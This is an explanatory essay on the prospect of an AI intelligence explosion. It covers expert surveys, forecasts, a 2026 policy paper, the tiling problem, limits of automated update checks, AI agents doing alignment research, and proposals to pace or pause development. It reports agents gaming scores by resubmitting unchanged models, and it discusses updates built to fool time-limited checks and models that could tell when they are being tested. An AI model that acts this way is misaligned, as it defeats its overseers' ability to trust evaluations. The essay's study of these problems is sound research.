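That isn't a majority for foom, because the argument allows up to five years and concerns technology in general. Other respondents answered questions closer to foom, which asked them to assume that AI could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and 80 per cent within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians over the same periods were 10 per cent and 60 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the same survey, concludes that the median participant didn't expect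 a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial chance. The 10 per cent may slightly overstate the chance respondents gave to foom, since the question also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper than people.

Small changes in wording can change such answers greatly. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to take part, though seniority made little difference to how many feared an extremely bad outcome.

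Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. The Harvard question differed slightly and came more than two years later, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. Surveys of AI safety leaders have the same problem. As a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out, people who think very capable AI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

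The best source for their reasons is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. (Krueger is the critic of the 2026 ICLR workshop on self-improving AI.) Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two said it could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

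In the study's own, weaker wording, all but two interviewees were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it were the natural result of automating AI research. The other two disliked the term. Sixteen of the interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, so it seems that most thought an explosion was possible but many doubted it would be very explosive.

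The sample also leans towards people who already cared about the question. Field and his co-authors invited 182 researchers. They found seven of their participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven had worked at a leading AI company. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, funded the study. One author did most of the interview coding alone, with Claude sorting some of the answers into categories.

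Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher said that insiders had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also thought that people who believe in the scenario tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. The split is probably partly because insiders know more and partly because the companies attract people who already agree. The progress that METR later measured inside Anthropic is evidence for the insiders' view.

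### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and forecasters with strong records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A technology that important could still develop gradually, so this isn't a prediction of foom. The experts disagreed widely about what AI would be able to do. A quarter gave an 81 per cent chance that it would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent.

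Such figures are easy to misread, as another result from the same panel shows. The institute reported a 23 per cent probability that its rapid scenario for AI progress would match the world of 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could therefore answer 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the error.

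The panel has the broadest membership of these groups, but its forecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. Nobody has a good record of predicting events decades ahead. These answers also predate METR's report from inside Anthropic.

That report had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026)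 were only slightly earlier.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

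Their main evidence was that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a figure they derived from METR's estimates. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave an arrival by the end of 2027, and extending the productivity gains reported by staff gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's figure, the median date was February 2027.

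It's reasonable to change a forecast a lot after such a surprise, but a model that gave the current situation less than a 1 in 25 chance may also predict the next twelve months poorly. Lifland and colleagues admit that they couldn't determine why it failed. Most of their methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so the methods are much less independent than they look. The group also campaigns for a slowdown, and says it published quickly because it considered the matter urgent.

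Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks the update goes slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He also reports that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a gradual take-off, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a warning from 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

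Chan and colleagues describe the familiar loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems. They focus on software improvements because a company can put a better system to work almost at once.

One estimate of the potential AI workforce starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens a day that OpenAI has the computing power to generate. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the two gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument from growth rates. The world's research effort grows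 by less than 5 per cent a year, but the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans. Once AI's total is about as large as the human total, overall research effort would suddenly grow much faster.

Chan and colleagues then consider the main obstacles. They think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, though the data are limited. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say a shortage of data would matter much more in some fields than in others. They have only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence about long training runs.

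They base their optimism about diminishing returns on estimates of the return to research in three areas of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1, as all three central values are, but two of the 90 per cent ranges extend below 1. Using average values, and ignoring shortages of computing power and data, they calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

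That timetable depends on their average λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Most of the models described earlier instead assume that extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same return to research, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years. Algorithms would also have to become nearly a million times as efficient, compared with less than 400 times in the original calculation, and progress might well reach a ceiling before then.

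The paper gives no probability for an explosion. It says productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, though gains from newer systems were probably getting close. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but later adds that the authors, who wrote "could", consider it far from certain.

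They argue that the possibility is serious enough for governments to act on three priorities:

- **Find out what is happening inside AI companies.** Governments could require reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff and computing. Independent evaluators could also work inside the companies.
- **Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion.** Options include safety conditions for further development, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and the means to pause particular work in data centres. Countries could negotiate agreements and fund research on how to verify them.
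- **Prepare society to adapt.** Governments could write emergency plans, use AI to respond faster, strengthen legal limits on their own use of AI, and build defences against AI-assisted biological attacks.

Chan and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite. They still want the preparations made early because normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun. They also point out that some defences can't speed up as much as the threats. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine.

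The list of names shows that the idea has support well beyond its traditional believers, but it is weak evidence of how many experts agree, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign. Two authors, Eth and Davidson, had already published some of the main arguments for an explosion. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that gain if investors believe AI will soon do its own research. But the paper also calls for governments to supervise those same companies much more closely, which would be odd if the warning were only advertising.

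### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doesn't think large language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, foom can't start from anything like today's systems, however many copies a company runs. That would rule out the timetable of Lifland and colleagues, but not a fast take-off from some later design. Byrnes holds roughly this combination of views.

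*AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article published by tportal in January 2026, relays a Guardian report in which Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, says many people had pushed their forecasts later over the previous year because they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. Those abilities are still uneven, but forecasts have since started moving earlier. Murray also expected social inertia to slow any real transformation. Inertia would do little to stop a self-improvement loop that ran mostly inside one company.

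Others doubt the pace of self-improvement more than the idea itself. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who pointed to shortages of data and computing power. It also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's claims but also a lot of sincere belief.

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, objects to the word "self" in "self-improvement". He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of better music. Agents in a swarm are usually copies of one model, so they tend to choose the same tasks and make the same mistakes. Something has to judge their work, and something has to notice when that judging goes wrong. As evidence, he cites failed attempts by Claude agents to answer unpublished research questions, in which the agents kept pursuing an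 approach after it had clearly stopped working. If people are still the ones who change direction, then the system that improves is a company using AI, not an AI that could take off on its own.

This is a good description of how agents fail today, and it identifies what a company would have to automate. The microphone comparison is less convincing, because experiments add new information and a feedback loop doesn't. If an agent's new training method makes a model worse, measurements will show it even if every agent expected an improvement. A company can also mix models with different training to get more variety. And research could accelerate a great deal with a few people correcting its course, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic. Salvaggio's argument works best for questions where no quick experiment can correct a shared mistake, such as which line of research will matter in two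 years.

### Why someone might work on an unlikely scenario

A person can think foom improbable and still decide to work on it. The usual reasoning is about *expected value*, which multiplies how much good something would do by how likely it is to do it. For one additional researcher,

expected lives saved = probability of foom × fall in the risk of catastrophe × lives at stake.

The median answer in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI. This example uses that figure as the probability of a fast take-off, and its other numbers are invented. If 500 people already work on alignment for a fast take-off, and doubling their number would lower the chance of everyone dying in one by one percentage point, then each of the 500 newcomers lowers that chance by 0.002 points on average. With 8 billion lives at stake, each newcomer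 saves 0.1 × 0.00002 × 8 billion, or 16,000, lives in expectation.

The figure means little until the researcher compares it with other work she could do. Suppose a slower take-off is six times as likely, at 60 per cent, but 10,000 people are already preparing for it:

| | Foom | Slower take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 60% |
| People already working on it | 500 | 10,000 |
| Fall in risk if that number doubles | 1 point | 1 point |
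| Expected lives saved per newcomer | 16,000 | 4,800 |

On these numbers, she does over three times as much good by working on the less likely scenario, because each newcomer adds much more to a small field. If the foom field grew to 5,000 people and doubling it still had the same effect, the figure would drop to 1,600 and she should switch.

Many ordinary AI researchers accept part of this reasoning. In the AI Impacts survey, 70 per cent said work on the alignment problem was at least as valuable as work on other problems in AI. But 57 per cent thought the problem was harder, which is a reason to worry about the third row.

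### Tiny probabilities

Critics of this kind of calculation often cite a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. By the same calculation, the person should hand over the wallet if the reward is large enough, however unlikely the stranger is to deliver it. The researcher in the example may seem to be falling for the same trick, because her chance of personally preventing a catastrophe is only two in a million.

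That chance is small mainly because she is one of many. The 500 newcomers together have one chance in a thousand of saving everybody, and most governments would consider that worth paying 500 salaries for. The scenario itself isn't a remote possibility either, if 10 per cent is anywhere near right. The objection is much stronger when people also count everyone who might ever live. With 10^16 future lives at stake, one chance in a trillion of saving them is worth 10,000 lives on average, and almost any project that can describe a way it might prevent extinction could claim odds like that.

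The example depends heavily on guesses, even when it leaves out future generations. If foom has a 1 per cent chance, 5,000 people already work on it, and doubling them lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each newcomer saves 16 lives instead of 16,000. Many people could do better than that by giving part of an ordinary salary to a good health charity. Research can also backfire, since a method for making AI obey instructions makes it more useful and may speed up the race. If 40 per cent of projects backfired, and each did as much harm as a successful project did good, four fifths of the benefit would disappear.

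### Leverage in slower scenarios

A slower take-off may give researchers more influence, because they would have time to test ideas on successive systems and persuade companies to adopt them. If doubling the field working on slower take-off lowered the risk by four percentage points instead of one, each newcomer to it would save an expected 19,200 lives, more than a newcomer to the foom field would.

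Some AI risks would also be worth preventing even without an intelligence explosion. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, concludes that estimates of existential risk should be lower, but warns that AI which never improves itself could still hack, deceive people or control weapons. He thinks the harm could be comparable to a nuclear war or a pandemic. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* cites researchers who map the paths to catastrophe as separate branches of a tree, which makes it possible to see which measures would block several at once. For instance, secure computer systems would help against both a runaway AI and an ordinary criminal.

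The timing of take-off can be a reason to work on foom or a reason not to. If take-off is slow and decades away, most of the people who will work on it haven't started yet, so today's researcher is easy to replace. If it is fast and close, only people who are ready now can help. This is an argument for experienced researchers to concentrate on foom, but not for a student who needs two years of training, because she would be too late to help in a take-off that began and ended in 2027.

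Mowshowitz advises preparing for both early and late timelines. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 take-off would allow, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

### Work that may not fit the systems

Work on foom may also turn out to concern the wrong kind of AI. A commenter on *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* recalls an early worry about an AI that single-mindedly pursued one misaligned goal. The commenter thinks this worry has become less relevant because language models that imitate people will probably come first and would have to deal with that danger themselves. Research on language models could also become less relevant if somebody finds the very different algorithm that Byrnes expects.

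In the example, a three-in-four chance that the work won't apply cuts its value from 16,000 lives to 4,000, less than the value of work on the slower scenario. But work on the slower scenario can also go out of date, and there is more time for that to happen. A take-off that starts next year will start with models close to today's, so methods tested on today's models have a decent chance of working on the first few generations, though perhaps not on the last.

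A researcher can limit wasted work by choosing problems that don't depend on how a system works inside. A rule that makes companies report how much of their research is done by AI would be just as useful if another kind of system replaced language models. A tool for examining the inside of one type of network might then have to be rebuilt from scratch, but it could reveal faults that no reporting rule would.

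## What research on the scenario consists of

The oldest technical work on foom studies how a system that designs its own successor can trust that successor, a problem that arises whether the system is a neural network or something nobody has invented yet. Newer projects use AI agents as alignment researchers, try to keep people involved in AI research, measure the self-improvement feedback loop, or look for ways to slow it down. Research on foom therefore needs very different skills, from mathematical logic to diplomacy.

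### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI acts only after proving that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The parent can't check every proof the successor will find, because that would mean doing all the successor's thinking itself. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

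Researchers call this the *tiling problem* because a property that each agent passes to the next repeats like a tile across a floor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents work in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares treat an agent's reliable reasoning about its future versions as one part of making an intelligence explosion safe.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes the guarantee very hard to get. It applies to any formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic. Let S be the statement "opening the valve is safe", and suppose the system accepts that if it can prove S, then S is true. Löb's argument goes like this:

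1. Logicians can write a sentence L that means "if this system can prove L, then S is true".
2. Suppose the system could prove L. It could also prove that it had done so, by checking the proof. Together with what L says, that would give it a proof of S.
3. The system accepts that a proof of S makes S true. So it now knows that if it can prove L, then S is true.
4. That is exactly what L says, so the system has proved L.
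5. By step 2, it can therefore prove S.

The same argument applies beyond valves. A system that trusted all its own proofs in advance could prove any action safe, including one that would kill everybody. So a consistent system can't trust its own proofs in general, or those of a successor with the same axioms. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a machine about to rewrite itself needs assurance that it will reason correctly afterwards, but it can't even affirm that it reasons correctly now.

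The parent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. One of their constructions has the drawback that its agents believe a standard theory of mathematics contains a contradiction.

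One objection is that modern AI doesn't work by proof. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the field's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than the assumptions about probability behind it. The objection has become stronger since then, because companies decide whether to use a new language model by looking at test results.

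*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that weigh probabilities, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. Its simplest result concerns an agent that chooses in advance one plan covering every situation it might face. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself leads to the same outward behaviour as some plan in which it doesn't. If the world rewards only behaviour, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer rewriting itself.

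Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't predict. An agent that decides one step at a time does need that trust, and it can fall into traps. Suppose an agent has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other self pressed red, the expected payoff is $4 for red and only $2 for green, so it may settle for the smaller prize. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself. The second theorem assumes that such traps don't occur, which its authors call bold and unjustifiable. They also say tiling theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

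A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests avoiding much of the difficulty by assuming that the learning algorithm never changes, while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. That may be reasonable for a first powerful system, but it leaves out what makes foom frightening, which is that the AI improves its own learning algorithm. Working on the full problem requires mathematical logic, probability and decision theory, but hardly any computing power.

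### Checks that can't be perfect

A company would probably use an automated check to decide whether to accept an AI's proposed improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such check can both accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof constructs an update that runs a copy of the check on the update itself. The update behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. The same problem arises if the check only has to find some improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging each one. It also arises if the check flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, because a computer could work through every possible sequence of flips and turn it into a perfect check.

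The guarantees return if the check considers a limited number of updates and runs each for a limited time, but they then cover only performance within that time. Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise the measured score every time while true performance falls. Suppose the check runs each system for an hour. Each update raises the score in the first hour by one point and lowers it in the second hour by two. After ten updates, the measured score is 10 points higher, but the total over both hours is 10 points lower.

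This theorem covers the worst case, in which an update contains a copy of the test it has to pass. Few real updates do, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often an ordinary check would fail. A check can still avoid ever approving a bad update by rejecting nearly everything, but it would then block useful updates too.

### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI did much of the early work on tiling. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI focused mainly on the foundations of agency from 2013, shifted between 2017 and 2020 to alignment research that involved more engineering, and then prioritised policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development.

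Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he lost his job when MIRI eliminated the agent foundations team as part of this change. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI said that "parting ways made the most sense". A reader objected that a pause is only useful if somebody uses the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for one should want this research to continue. The objection is fair, but a small organisation that expects disaster within years may reasonably put everything into getting the pause first. In December, MIRI (2024) said it still supported some alignment research, but considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Demski's 2025 results came after he had left.

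### AI agents as alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI can do alignment research, using agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to train ten common faults out of small open models:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
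| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
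| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read each other's findings, but couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

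On each of three to five benchmarks, researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average was 40 per cent. This stopped agents from scoring well by fixing only the easy parts.

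The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never worked on, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues had an agent work on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

They also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, not counting the chips that trained the models. A human researcher cost $150 an hour.

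The setup of the comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. Each human idea got a single attempt, while the agents' result is the best of about 150, some of which will have been lucky. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. Given another attempt, a researcher who had seen that result could have tried a gentler version of the idea.

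More surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. They did about as well in 30 runs where they had to start from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For well-defined faults with good benchmarks, this kind of human guidance may already be unnecessary.

Another experiment comes closer to what a company might do during a take-off. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch's capabilities index. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the capability gap was small, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The final score also came from the kind of audit Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on.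 Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten faults, not alignment as a whole.

A partner for this work needs to be good at machine-learning engineering and, increasingly, at building benchmarks, because agents can't fix a fault that nobody can measure.

### Whether to believe the automated researcher

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported method. They note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

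In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next one is safe. People hand over more of the work each time. They argue that this could produce a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous system, even if the agents are honest and don't sabotage the work.

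Much of alignment research consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. One such task is deciding how well a good score on an honesty test predicts the behaviour of a much more capable system. Another is combining many studies into a single estimate of risk.

The second task can go badly wrong even if every study is sound. Suppose five tests would each miss a misaligned AI 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it one time in 100,000. But if half of each test's misses come from a shared assumption, such as that the AI can't tell it's being tested, all five fail together about 5 per cent of the time, even though each test still misses only 10 per cent of the time. Treating the tests as independent would then underestimate the risk by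 a factor of about 5,000.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research done by AI. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Training an AI to produce work that reviewers approve of removes only the errors they notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. People might not discover such errors until they had released a misaligned superintelligence.

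This is compatible with the good results on the ten faults, all of which have benchmarks, but it means those results are little evidence about the judgements that matter most in a take-off. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train AI on tasks that people can check and hope its skill carries over to the others, or break the hard tasks into parts that people can judge. The second approach still lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. Progress here needs people who understand statistics and how scientific fields go wrong, as well as people who can train models.

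### Keeping people in the loop

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that developers build AI specifically to do research with people rather than replace them, so that each improves the other's abilities. Developers would create benchmarks for skills such as finding a good problem, planning an experiment together or explaining a failure, and then train models to do better on them. Weston and Foerster expect this to work for collaboration because similar effort made models much better at coding.

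Some researchers claim that people and AI doing AI research together would be both faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself. They expect it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI isn't yet ready to improve itself unaided. People who take part in every step would also have more chances to notice if the research is heading somewhere bad.

Weston and Foerster offer no supporting experiments, and the argument about speed may not hold for long. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once waiting for a human contribution slows a project without improving it, a company that wants to win a race will stop waiting. The 30 runs in which human ideas made no difference are an early sign of this, though only for faults with good benchmarks. Those runs also involved little collaboration, since the researchers supplied one idea at the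 start and then left.

The safety argument is stronger, but it depends on people understanding what they approve. A researcher who signs off on forty AI-designed experiments a day has only nominal oversight of them. Weston and Foerster accept that their approach would eventually lead to a superintelligence able to improve itself, so their proposal mainly affects how people get there and how much they learn on the way.

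Researchers could fairly easily test whether people and AI notice mistakes better together than alone. They could give the same problems to people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and record which group notices a planted mistake. This requires experience running experiments on human subjects, which few machine-learning researchers have.

### Modelling and measuring the loop

Economists and forecasters study how strong the feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows connect factors such as algorithms, capabilities and research effort, and they assign an elasticity to each arrow. They multiply the elasticities along each route from better algorithms back to further improvement, then add up the results. Progress keeps accelerating if the total is above 1.

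In Jones's notation, the direct route has a strength of 1 − β, because ideas get harder to find. The route through more capable AI has a strength of λ × e × c, where e is the elasticity of research effort to capability and c is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The condition is

(1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1,

which rearranges to (λ/β) × e × c > 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration given earlier. The advantage of the diagram is that another loop just adds another term. If the direct route contributes 0.4 and the route through capability 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress fades. A third route worth 0.15, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips, would bring the total to 1.05.

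The weakness of this work is its data. Outsiders can measure how much less computing time it takes to match an old model. For example, training a system to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing time in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of roughly 2.5-fold a year. But outsiders can learn little from such measurements about what companies have discovered recently and kept secret.

Cunningham and colleagues most want direct measures of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produced, along with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the division of research spending. They chose measures they think companies could publish without revealing much.

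A different estimate of how fast research effort grows could change the forecast. Suppose efficiency triples each year but research effort grows sixfold instead of threefold. The return to research is log 3 / log 6, or about 0.6, instead of 1. To sustain the loop, a model that scores one point higher on the capabilities index would then have to make research 25 per cent more productive, instead of 15 per cent.

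People with little background in machine learning can contribute a lot to this research. Forethought's *Careers* page lists modelling the rate of AI progress among the organisation's main topics, and its staff have backgrounds in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics. The hardest part may be persuading companies to share their data, which takes contacts and patience more than mathematical skill.

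### Slowing or pausing the loop

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already have to write them. For AI that does research, the case would have to be made before the training run, because by the time of release the company would already be using the model to build its successor.

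At that point there is no model to test, so the company has to predict the model's faults from earlier models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on past generations to predict each model's failures from what people knew about the one before. This might work while each model resembles the last, but it would be least reliable after a large jump. A safety case can also contain the kind of shared error that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own safety case.

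*Embedded evaluators* are outside specialists who work inside a company with access to its models and records, as in METR's October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic. Unlike readers of a published report, they can see unreleased models and ask why a test didn't happen. But they depend on the company for access, and they can't stop a training run unless someone gives them that power.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, starting with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied there was no need for the whole industry to slow down, and CBS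 News quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The first step makes the other two more practical. Two companies might both prefer to slow down, but neither wants to do so alone. If evaluators inside each company could confirm to the other that the largest training runs had stopped, both would have less reason to cheat, though this would not restrain a third company that never joined.

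An agreement would also have to cover more than the largest training runs. If companies paused those runs for six months but continued their research, and efficiency kept tripling every year, the same chips would do about 1.7 times as much when the runs resumed, which would immediately make up some of the delay. Limiting research would mean limiting experiments, which are smaller and much easier to hide. Designing enforceable rules takes lawyers, auditors, diplomats, and engineers who can tell from a company's records what its chips have been doing.

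MIRI's proposed suspension goes much further than pacing. It would provide more time if it worked, but it requires agreement between governments that have so far mostly preferred to compete.

### If take-off turns out to be slow

Training known faults out of models is useful at almost any speed of AI progress, because people already use models that flatter them or obey instructions hidden in a web page. It is probably the safest choice for a researcher who doubts that foom will happen. The methods might need replacing every few years, but they would do some good in the meantime.

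Keeping people in the loop is easier in a slow take-off. If a project lasts a year, a week of human discussion adds little delay, and people have time to learn from the AI they work with. In a fast take-off, the same habits might last only a few months.

Work on tiling matters most if AI rewrites itself many times, but its theorems are still far from practical use and are unlikely to be ready for a take-off in 2027. A slow take-off would give mathematicians more time. In a fast one, AI might help with the proofs, since a computer can check them, but somebody would still have to decide whether the theorems describe the systems companies are building.

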